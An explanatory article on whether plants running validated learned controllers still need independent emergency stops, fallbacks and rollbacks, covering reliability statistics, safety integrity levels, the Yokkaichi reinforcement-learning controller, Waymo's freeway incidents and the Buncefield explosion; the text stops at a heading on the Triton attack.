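# Emergency stop and rollback for validated autonomous controllers in critical infrastructure

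## What are emergency stops, fallbacks and rollbacks, and what does validation establish?

Autonomous controllers are programs that operate a system's valves, pumps, switches or brakes without a person approving each action. Plants that use them usually keep a way to take control away from them. An emergency stop halts the process, a fallback controller takes over so the process can continue, and a rollback restores an earlier version of the software. Whether a plant still needs these measures after the controller has passed its tests is easiest to see on a single piece of equipment.

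For example, a chemical plant might have a tank that holds 200 cubic metres of flammable liquid. A pump fills the tank from one unit, and another unit draws from it. A controller trained by trial and error in a simulator sets the pump speed and the inlet valve to keep the tank about 80 percent full. It has passed every test the engineers set. A red button beside the tank cuts the pump and shuts the inlet, and the plant's computers still hold the old control program, which did the same job less well. Both need upkeep, and someone will eventually press the button by accident. The question is whether the plant may remove the button and the old program.

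The tank is invented, but it resembles a real system. At the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a learned controller has held the liquid level in a distillation column since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a highly flammable hydrocarbon. Yokogawa (2022), the supplier, reported a first autonomous run of 35 days, and Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, conference coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, the controller has now run for more than four years without a problem traceable to the model. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, who both benefit from reporting success. The ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said the learned model was "never the only safety barrier", as the plant kept its alarms, its interlocks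 (automatic locks that block an action unless certain conditions hold) and the operators' ability to switch the AI off.

### Some terms

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, sensors and actuators that run physical processes, as distinct from office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, covers building automation and transport systems as well as factories. All of this equipment detects or causes changes in the physical world.

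The definition above doesn't require a controller to learn from data, so it includes a thermostat and the tank's old control program. Learning matters because nobody wrote down the rule a learned controller uses to choose a valve position, so nobody can read the rule and object to it. Until recently, machine learning in OT mostly gave advice, for example on when a pump would need maintenance. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, who runs that industrial security company, describes early adopters moving AI into the control loop itself, with some first deployments in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He adds that pressure from boards and investors is reducing the time for testing and validation. Lee sells monitoring for such systems, so he may have a commercial interest in emphasizing this shift, but the Yokkaichi column is at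 least one case of it.

The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers have validated a controller. For the tank, it might be an inflow of 20 to 60 cubic metres an hour, liquid between 5 and 35 °C, and a working level gauge. A safe state is a condition in which the system can stay without causing harm. For the tank, that means the pump is off, the inlet is shut and there is some room left at the top. The state must remain safe as conditions change. For example, a tank that is safe at 99 percent full on a cold night may be unsafe by the afternoon, after the sun has warmed the liquid and made it expand.

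### What a passed test means

Saying that a controller "passed every test" can mean that it was verified or that it was validated. Verification checks that the controller meets its specification. Validation provides evidence that it does its job acceptably in the conditions where it will operate.

Suppose the tank's specification requires a level between 75 and 85 percent and a new valve position every second. A controller can meet both requirements as written and still overfill the tank, because whoever wrote the specification assumed the level gauge was accurate, and this plant's gauge sticks in January when the liquid thickens. Verification against the specification won't reveal this problem, but validation might if it includes operation in January.

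A learned controller depends more on validation than a hand-written one does. An engineer who writes a control program by hand can trace each line to a sentence of the specification. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used at Yokkaichi, a numerical score for good and bad results replaces much of the specification. Checking that the software correctly computes what it learned is therefore little evidence that it learned the right thing.

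The Yokkaichi team validated the controller in stages. They trained it on a simulator of the column, then compared its behaviour with past operating records, including how it responded to problems, and with live data. They retrained it when they could not explain an action or see an energy benefit. For six months, operators read the controller's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The team then let it move the two valves directly, within fixed limits. The 35-day (840-hour) run had no manual takeovers and no batches below specification. Control Global reports that over the following year the controller handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and daily changes in the feedstock, and used about 40 percent less steam than the operators had.

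That is respectable evidence, but only that this version of the controller kept the column within limits under these conditions and with these instruments. Any of these conditions can change. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, warns of model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a plant's data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The version can change too. The plant put a new, more stable model into service in April 2022, as plant staff and the supplier recount in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. The 840 hours of evidence therefore apply to the earlier model.

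Validating a controller also does not protect against many hazards that arise outside it. If a lorry backs into the tank's fill pipe, someone will need to press the emergency stop, however well the controller did in its trials.

### Four ways to step in

Suppose a blockage closes the tank's outlet while liquid comes in at 60 cubic metres an hour, and the learned controller keeps the inlet open. The level rises by half a percentage point a minute. If the tank starts 80 percent full, the liquid reaches the brim in 40 minutes.

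An operator who notices the problem can press the emergency stop. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from the German statutory accident insurers' research institute, describes this as a function that a single human action triggers, and that must bring the hazardous process to a standstill as quickly as possible without creating new hazards. On the tank, the button cuts power to the pump and shuts the inlet valve through wiring that bypasses the controller. If the valve takes ten seconds to close, at most another 170 litres get in. The operator takes longer than the valve, because they have to be there, notice the problem and decide to act. Afterwards the tank is part-filled and at rest, the unit upstream has nowhere to send its product, and the controller may still be issuing commands that no longer reach the valve. Somebody has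 to resolve these issues before resetting the button.

A trip does much the same to the pump and the valve, but it is triggered by a measured limit. Chemical plants usually use a safety instrumented system for this. Stouffer and colleagues describe it as sensors, logic and final elements, such as valves, that bring a process to a safe state when it crosses a preset threshold. They say it is often separate from normal control, so that a fault there leaves the protection intact. A level switch set at 95 percent would shut the tank's inlet 30 minutes into the overfill, with ten minutes to spare, even if nobody was watching. It would not respond to a leaking flange, because a leak does not raise the level. The switch can also go off when there is no danger, which operators call a spurious trip. The tank then stands idle until they find the cause.

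Handover keeps the liquid moving and changes only what, or who, sets the valve. The switch can take a second if the old control program has been running in the background. A person needs longer, because they must first work out what is going on. Whichever takes over gets the process in the condition the learned controller left it, and a takeover at 94 percent leaves two minutes to act before the trip. Staff at Yokkaichi said they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", meaning the plant's ordinary distributed control system. For those two valves, the fallback was an operator adjusting them about every 15 minutes, because conventional automation had never been able to control them. During the 35-day run, several operators rang a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was adjusting the valves in ways they had not thought of.

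Rollback replaces the controller with an earlier version that has a known record, but it does not lower the level in the tank. Engineers have to load the earlier version and check it before putting it in charge. Half an hour would be quick, and by then the level switch would have tripped. Rollback is therefore of little use against an overfill in progress, and its purpose is to keep the same fault from recurring. CISA advises operators to maintain a "known good state" so that they can tell when to restore from a backup. The Yokkaichi staff, who were working on a new model, said they could go right back to the current one if the new one failed. If the fault lies in something both learned versions share, such as the simulator used to train them, rollback is a weaker remedy than handing over to the old control program.

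### Three stop categories

"Stop" is itself ambiguous, since a machine can come to rest with or without power. The standard IEC 60204-1 sorts this out. IEC (2016), the international electrotechnical standards body, wrote it for the electrical equipment of machines, so it fits the tank's pump better than the tank as a whole, but the distinctions carry over. Werner and colleagues give the three categories with examples:

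- Category 0 removes power at once. Someone opens a safety guard, the drive loses power, and the motor coasts to a halt unbraked.
- Category 1 uses power to brake and removes it once the machine has stopped. The drum of a sugar centrifuge weighs tons and can break loose if it goes out of balance, so the drive must slow it as fast as possible. Coasting would take too long.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. A machinist who needs to measure a workpiece halfway through machining wants the tool to hold its exact position, which it would lose without power.

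An emergency stop is either category 0 or category 1. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), a trade article, recommends category 0 for a fire and category 1 for a rolling mill, where a sudden power cut would leave the metal sheet under tension and it could snap. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, uses category 1 for the red emergency stop button and category 2 for the pause triggered when a protective device, such as a light curtain, detects someone too close.

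A controlled stop of the centrifuge relies on the drive control for braking, but the drive control may be the part that has failed. Werner and colleagues point out that a defective drive control could speed the drum up instead of slowing it down, so they call it essential to monitor the deceleration separately and cut the power if the speed does not fall as it should. Likewise, asking the tank's learned controller to ramp the pump down gently is a sensible way to stop, provided that something outside the controller checks that the flow is actually falling.

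### Safe at standstill, or bound to keep running

All three categories end with the machine at rest, which is not always safe. Werner and colleagues note that their circuit examples apply only where a drive is safe without power. A hoist without power, for example, drops its load unless a brake catches it.

The nearest safe state for an aircraft in cruise is on the ground, perhaps half an hour away, and something has to fly it there. A power grid has to match generation to demand from second to second, and stopping it causes a blackout. In both cases, switching off the autonomous controller makes sense only if something else takes over almost immediately. The tank is an easier case, because still liquid can be left in a closed tank. The column that feeds it is hot and boiling, so it is harder to leave without control. Stouffer and colleagues note that many OT processes are continuous in this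 way, and that their operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

The safety position is that a plant should keep its emergency stop and its previous control program. Proponents argue that validation covers the conditions somebody thought to test, that the plant will eventually operate outside them, and that a stop that works independently of the controller limits the harm when this happens. CISA is close to this position. It asks operators to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems and to plan how to bypass or replace the AI.

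Under the operational position, every stop and fallback must be justified like any other equipment. Stouffer and colleagues call unexpected outages of industrial processes "unacceptable", and each extra way of halting the tank could also halt it needlessly, through a faulty switch or an accidental press. If the validated controller runs the tank better than the old program did, switching back may be the riskier choice.

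## Can testing show that a controller no longer needs a stop?

The operational position is strongest when the learned controller very rarely fails. If a plant could show that its controller would overfill the tank less than once in a thousand years, it would be hard to justify an emergency stop that someone presses by accident every two years. How much a plant can learn from a trial depends mostly on how long the trial lasts.

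### The rule of three

Suppose the controller fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures an hour. The chance that it gets through a trial of $T$ hours without failing is then

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

A trial of length $T$ has probability $e^{-\lambda T}$ of ending without a failure, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. By convention, engineers rule out any rate that would have made this probability less than 5 percent. Setting $e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda T = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so the highest rate they cannot rule out after a failure-free trial is about $3/T$, a result known as the rule of three. To demonstrate a given mean time between failures, a trial must therefore run about three times that long without a failure.

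The 840-hour run at Yokkaichi therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the controller fails no more than once in 280 hours on average, or about every 12 days. Four years without a failure would lower that limit to once in 16 months, if a single unchanged controller had run the whole time. The true rate may be far lower, but a trial of that length cannot show it.

A tank of flammable liquid might call for a stricter target, such as fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours (about 1,100 years). To show this, the plant would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take about 3,400 years on one tank or 3.4 years on a thousand tanks. A single failure during the trial raises the bound from $3/T$ to about $4.7/T$, so the trial must then last about 47 million hours in total.

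*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95 percent confidence means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a trial without failures would have been at most 5 percent. It does not mean that the controller has a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that claim also needs some judgement about the controller from before the trial.

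Software doesn't wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explains this rate in terms of the program's inputs. The faults are in the program from the start, but when they cause errors depends on the inputs, which vary randomly with the program's surroundings. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs triggers an error, and the program reads $K$ inputs an hour, the failure rate is $\lambda = Kp$.

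The result therefore lapses when the program or its environment changes. A new version of the program has a different set of inputs that trigger errors, and a new environment changes how often those inputs occur. Either change produces a new $p$, which the trial did not measure. The thousand-tank shortcut has a related weakness, because the tanks must run identical software and must between them meet conditions as varied as one tank would meet in 3,400 years. If all the tanks are tested in the same mild winter, the trial doesn't show how the controller handles a cold snap.

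The formula also treats each input as independent of the others. A controller that sets the tank's valve every second makes about three million decisions in 840 hours, but most of them nearly repeat the one before. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the independence assumption by giving the program a separate, unknown probability of failing again immediately after a failure.

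### The case against ultra-high reliability claims

Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and they argue that no experiment can establish that a system is this reliable. Their main example is a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

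Testing can take impractically long even if testers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this approach on published data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

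Separate teams could also write three versions of the program and let the majority decide, but programmers tend to have trouble with the same difficulties, so the versions may fail together. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than independence would predict. Rare joint failures are also hard to find by testing, just as rare failures of a single program are. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure.

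Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same limit in 1993 by asking how long a clean record is likely to continue. Suppose an assessor starts with no preference among possible failure rates. After $T$ clean hours, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours works out at

$$\frac{T}{T+t}.$$

For $t = T$ this is one half, so after 840 hours without failure, the chance of another 840 without failure is even. High confidence in a very long failure-free run requires either an even longer period of observation or strong prior grounds for confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual grounds, such as a careful development process and experience with similar products, and found that none could support a claim of ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that science can justify as "relatively modest".

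A modest level of reliability may be enough. If an overfill would only make a mess, the plant's operators might accept one every ten years, and a test on thirty similar tanks could demonstrate that rate in a year. The argument against testing is strongest where a failure could kill people.

Butler and Finelli also describe an exception that matters more for process plants than for aircraft. A system that makes few decisions needs far less testing time if testers can simulate each decision quickly. The operators at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes. A controller working at that pace would make 120 million decisions in 30 million hours, and a simulator that took a tenth of a second for each would finish in 139 days on one computer. Butler and Finelli set such systems aside because these systems are not usually considered real-time, and they add that someone must also check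 whether each answer was right.

For a slow process, the main obstacle is the simulator's fidelity rather than the length of the trial, because 30 million simulated hours measure the failure rate only inside the simulator. If nobody programmed the level gauge to stick in January, the trial will not show how the controller handles that fault, even though it covers 3,400 Januaries.

### Proof, prior confidence and operating history

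A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, so engineers don't have to wait for failures. Butler and Finelli mention it as an alternative to experiment, based on reasoning. For the tank, engineers could add a rule that shuts the inlet whenever the gauge reads 90 percent or more. As with the emergency stop, at most about 170 litres enter while the valve closes, so the level never passes 90.1 percent, whatever the learned part of the controller does.

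The proof is correct, but it relies on a model of the plant's inflow, valve and gauge. If the real gauge sticks at 88 percent, the tank overflows even though the theorem remains true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that, for learned systems in general, a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the system's requirements and to assumptions about its environment. It also warns that proof methods scale badly when applied directly to large neural models. It is a position paper without measurements, but the tank shows why proofs about small models also need that connection.

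Assessors can also shorten a trial by using their prior confidence in the controller, such as confidence from knowing its design well. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could honestly supply one, and the result depends heavily on it when a trial produces no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that filling the gaps with convenient assumptions risks "dangerously unsound reasoning". Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor is prepared to defend, and uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Assessors first used it for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where any failure in testing was unacceptable. The 2020 paper extends it to vehicles that fail occasionally.

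Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure, before any trial, that the tank's controller fails less than once in 100 million hours. The target is still once in 10 million. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90 percent right at the edge of the assessor's belief, and the other 10 percent just beyond the target, where a bad controller is hardest to expose. To end up 95 percent confident, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1:

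$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-T/10^8}}{0.1\,e^{-T/10^7}} \ge 19.$$

This shortens the trial from 30 million clean hours to about 8.3 million. An assessor who starts 50 percent sure needs about 33 million hours, slightly more than under the rule of three, while one who starts 95 percent sure needs no trial. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise notes that high initial confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the starting confidence, which rests on design reviews and simulations that use a model of the plant.

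The method also needs detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows or overrules each planned move. The monitor can fail by overruling a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log does not record which kind of failure occurred, even cautious use of the data can lead to "dangerously optimistic conclusions". Sorting the failures is difficult because, when the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, which also depends on a model.

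Instead of running a trial, a supplier might offer operating history, such as a hundred million hours of use at other sites. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it will be practical in every case. The arithmetic is the same as for a trial, so the supplier must show that the sites ran the same version under similar conditions and noticed the failures. The last requirement is easy to overlook. If a level switch shut the inlet before the tank overflowed, the site may have logged a trip and never reported a controller failure.

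A supplier can also build this history gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which the supplier starts with a small deployment, uses its failure-free operation to calculate a cautious forecast for the next period, and expands the deployment as the forecast improves. Starting small limits the harm an unreliable controller can do early on, but the scheme still assumes that the next sites resemble those already in the record.

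### How a valid result expires

Most obviously, a trial result stops applying when the plant leaves the operating envelope. If the unit upstream starts sending the tank 70 cubic metres an hour, above the validated limit of 60, the trial provides no evidence of what the controller will do. An alarm on the inflow can detect that, but a condition nobody thought to list, such as a new additive that makes the liquid foam, is harder to detect. If such a condition occurs once in ten years on average, a 35-day trial has a 99 percent chance of missing it, and a year-long trial still has a 90 percent chance.

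Drift can spoil the result while every reading looks normal. Suppose the tank's gauge begins to read low, by an extra half a percentage point each month. The controller correctly keeps the reading at 80 percent. After ten months the tank is really 85 percent full, at the top of its permitted band, but the log shows 80 percent throughout. Only a second instrument or a manual check with a dipstick would reveal the error. A sudden sensor fault can mislead a controller faster, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where flight software acted on a false reading. The plant can also drift as a pump wears or a pipe narrows, so that a given valve position no longer produces the flow the controller learned to expect.

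An update ends the trial because it produces a different controller. Engineers can compare the old and new code of a hand-written program. Retraining a neural network, however, may change all its internal numbers, and its behaviour may change in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* therefore requires that the test evidence behind a reliability claim come from the same version of the software.

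Under that rule, frequent updates limit what testing can show. If a supplier updates the tank's controller every month, no version collects more than about 730 hours on one tank, enough to rule out failures as frequent as one every ten days. A thousand tanks would collect enough to rule out failures as frequent as one every 28 years or so. Salako and Muhammad cite recent methods that carry some evidence from one version to the next. One of them requires the assessor to assume that the update is an improvement, which is reasonable for most updates, but an update may also introduce a dangerous fault.

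### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published a far longer record than any chemical plant. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where average drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries were 95 percent lower.

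Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It calculates the human rate from police crash records and mileage in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because the regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent, so the finding of a reduction does not depend on it.

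Waymo has an interest in the answer, but others can check its figures against public data, and a peer-reviewed journal published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a large reduction in crashes, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (July 2026).

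Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on their crash rate in each city. In Los Angeles they drove 67 million miles, which puts the bound at 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and could have had none by luck.

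The crash record covers a limited range of driving conditions. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities gets appreciable snow. The controller also changed as the miles accumulated. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of those miles. Waymo decides whether a new software release is safe enough before releasing it, using a separate safety case rather than the crash record.

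Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports seven more incursions in the Bay Area in May. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

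On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless freeway driving. A department spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that the incidents had recurred after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed earlier incidents in May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

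These incidents involved no crash, so they don't affect the 82 percent figure. An average over hundreds of millions of miles mostly measures ordinary driving, for which Waymo's evidence is very good. Closed freeway lanes make up so few of those miles that a car could handle them badly every time without changing the average much. The same is true of other rare conditions, such as the power cut that left Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt on Route 101, but that isn't very reassuring, because three incursions without an injury are compatible with any chance of injury up to 63 percent per incursion. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need the rate at which they enter closed lanes, which crash statistics do not record.

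It is also risky to assume that an update is an improvement. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones again in November, after the company had identified the fault and taken corrective action. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so a thousand of them provide less independent evidence than their combined mileage suggests.

Waymo's record therefore gives some support to both positions. Waymo had to take its cars off the freeway after a year of passenger service there, and no one would have predicted this from an average. But it kept them running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. Stopping the city service too would have sent some passengers back to human drivers, who by Waymo's figures have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile.

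## How much does an independent stop reduce the risk?

It would take thousands of tank-years of testing to show that a tank overflows less than once in a thousand years, so plants instead reach such figures by putting several protections between a fault and an accident. Each protection will sometimes fail, and plants rely on them not failing together.

Engineers call these protections layers. On the tank, the learned controller is the first layer, because it usually keeps the level where it should be. An alarm at 90 percent could send an operator to the red button. The level switch trips the pump and the inlet at 95 percent, and a bund (a wall around the tank) holds the spill if everything else fails. Each time the controller lets the level rise towards the brim, engineers count a "demand" on the later layers. If the layers fail independently, the frequency of overflow is the frequency of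 demands multiplied by each later layer's probability of failure.

That chance is the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), averaged over time. Safety integrity levels are bands of PFD, each ten times stricter than the one before:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
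| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, the levels limit dangerous failures per hour instead. A SIL also includes design and documentation requirements, so a low PFD alone isn't enough to meet one.

### Hidden failures and the test interval

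A level switch can fail in two ways. It can trip when the tank isn't full, which operators notice at once, or it can jam in the "not full" position, a fault that stays hidden until somebody tests the switch or the tank overfills.

Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and engineers test the stop every $T$ hours and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is broken is close to zero. Just before the next one, it has grown to about $\lambda T$. The average is half of that:

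$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

If the tank's switch, relay and valve together have two such failures per million hours, and the plant tests them once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is

$$\frac{0.000002 \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 0.0088.$$

That is towards the weak end of the SIL 2 band. The stop fails on about one demand in 114, so if the controller causes a dangerous demand once in 10 years, the tank overflows about once in 1,140 years.

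This equals one overflow in 10 million hours, the target that would take about 3,400 tank-years to confirm by testing the controller alone. With the stop in place, the plant needs evidence for two much weaker claims. Running 30 tanks for a year without a dangerous demand would support the controller's figure of one such demand in 10 years. Running about 170 stops for a year without a hidden failure would support the stop's failure rate. Both results would hold at 95 percent confidence, and the two trials together would take about 200 equipment-years. The multiplication also assumes that the controller and the stop fail independently, which neither trial tests.

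The figure of 0.0088 is for equipment that acts automatically, whereas the red button depends on an operator pressing it. If operators miss one demand in ten, the button's PFD is about 0.11, even with good wiring, and a tank with only the button would overflow about once in 93 years. The automatic trip therefore provides most of the protection against overfilling, and the button is mainly for hazards that the switch can't detect.

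### When one fault disables both layers

A common-cause failure can disable the tank's gauge and its level switch together. The cold that makes the gauge stick in January can also jam the switch, if the switch uses a float in the same liquid. The controller then keeps filling the tank because the gauge shows no rise, and the switch never trips to stop it.

Suppose 5 percent of dangerous demands arise from something that also disables the stop. The stop works as before on the other 95 percent, so the overflow frequency becomes

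$$0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0088) \approx 0.0058 \text{ per year},$$

or about once in 170 years. The next table compares this with a much better controller, which makes a dangerous demand only once in 1,000 years.

| Overflow with the controller alone | With a fully independent stop | With 5 percent shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| once in 10 years | once in 1,140 years | once in 170 years |
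| once in 1,000 years | once in 114,000 years | once in 17,000 years |

A controller that errs a hundred times less often makes overflows a hundred times rarer, with or without shared failures, so the benefits of validation and the stop multiply. But shared failures make overflows nearly seven times more frequent in both rows, and a better stop can't make up for that. Testing the stop every month instead of every year would raise the first row's figure from 1,140 years to about 13,700 if the stop were fully independent, but only from 170 to 197 with 5 percent shared failures. Even if the stop had no other failures, those shared ones would limit the figure to 200 years.

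A spare stop helps less than one might hope, for the same reason. Suppose the plant adds a second, identical level switch and valve, so that either set can stop the flow. If the two sets failed independently, their joint PFD would be $(\lambda T)^2/3$, or about 0.0001. If 5 percent of the failures affected both sets (engineers call this share the beta factor), it would be about 0.0005. That is still a good result, but the second set doesn't protect against a fault that gives the controller false information and jams both switches, so the tank would still overflow about once in 198 years.

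The second row of the table is also based on the optimistic assumption that validation removes shared faults as readily as other faults. Engineers who haven't thought of the January problem will leave it out of both the controller's trials and the design of the stop. Suppose validation removes 99 percent of the ordinary faults and none of the shared ones. The controller then makes a dangerous demand once in 168 years instead of once in 10, but the stop is disabled for five out of six of those demands, so the tank overflows once in 200 years instead of once in 170. Once validation has removed most of the ordinary faults, almost all of the remaining risk comes from faults that the controller and the stop share.

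The plant also can't measure the shared fraction by waiting. By the rule of three, showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 300 demands without a joint failure. At one demand in 10 years, that is 3,000 tank-years, about as long as the trial that the stop was supposed to make unnecessary. Engineers have to argue for independence from the design instead. They can fit a switch that senses the level by a different physical principle from the gauge, give it its own power supply, and make sure that one stuck valve can't defeat both the controller and the stop. The tank's button and trip cut the pump as well as closing the inlet, so they can still stop the flow if the inlet valve sticks.

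The figures also give the operational position some support. If an overflow costs £50 million, the stop with 5 percent shared failures saves about £4.7 million a year behind the weaker controller and about £47,000 a year behind the better one. The smaller saving might not cover the stop's upkeep and occasional spurious trips. But it is hard to know which controller the plant has. Ten tank-years without an overflow don't settle it, because the weaker controller would achieve that 37 percent of the time.

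### Buncefield: a stop that was present but did not work

The tank that overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, in December 2005 had a level gauge and an independent high-level switch. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority, the two British agencies that jointly regulated such sites, explains why neither device prevented the overflow.

Petrol had been flowing into Tank 912 since the evening of 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stopped registering the rising level. The control room had three level alarms, but all three relied on that gauge, so none sounded. The high-level switch should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and set off its own alarm, but it did neither. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and a vapour cloud about 360 metres across formed and exploded just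 after six. The accident injured more than 40 people, though nobody died, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. The supplier hadn't made this clear to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a periodic test, the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or was free to fall into it.

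The PFD formula assumes that each test leaves the stop working, but at Buncefield testing left it disabled. If one yearly test in twenty disabled the invented tank's stop, and nobody noticed until the next test, the PFD would rise from 0.0088 to about 0.058. Testing more often would not bring the PFD back down, because each extra test is another chance to leave the lever loose.

The two faults were mechanically unrelated, but they had in common the way the site looked after the gauge and the switch. Someone comparing drawings of the two devices might well have called them independent. Motherwell installed the switch and also maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and none of the 14 failures were in the defect log. The operations manager didn't know how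 often the gauge failed, so he couldn't know how heavily the site relied on the switch. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

The depot's control room screen showed a red emergency "stop" button that was meant to close all the valves beside the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. Apart from the disabled switch, staff could shut the pipeline filling Tank 912 only by telephoning another terminal or using a manual call point on the neighbouring site. The Competent Authority says a working button might have helped, although the valves could have taken several minutes to close.

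Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The official investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tank. Better hardware was desirable, but the switch on Tank 912 was only 17 months old. Even a correct safety integrity level (SIL) calculation for the switch would have stopped being valid the first time somebody tested it without the padlock.

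### Triton: an attack on the safety system itself

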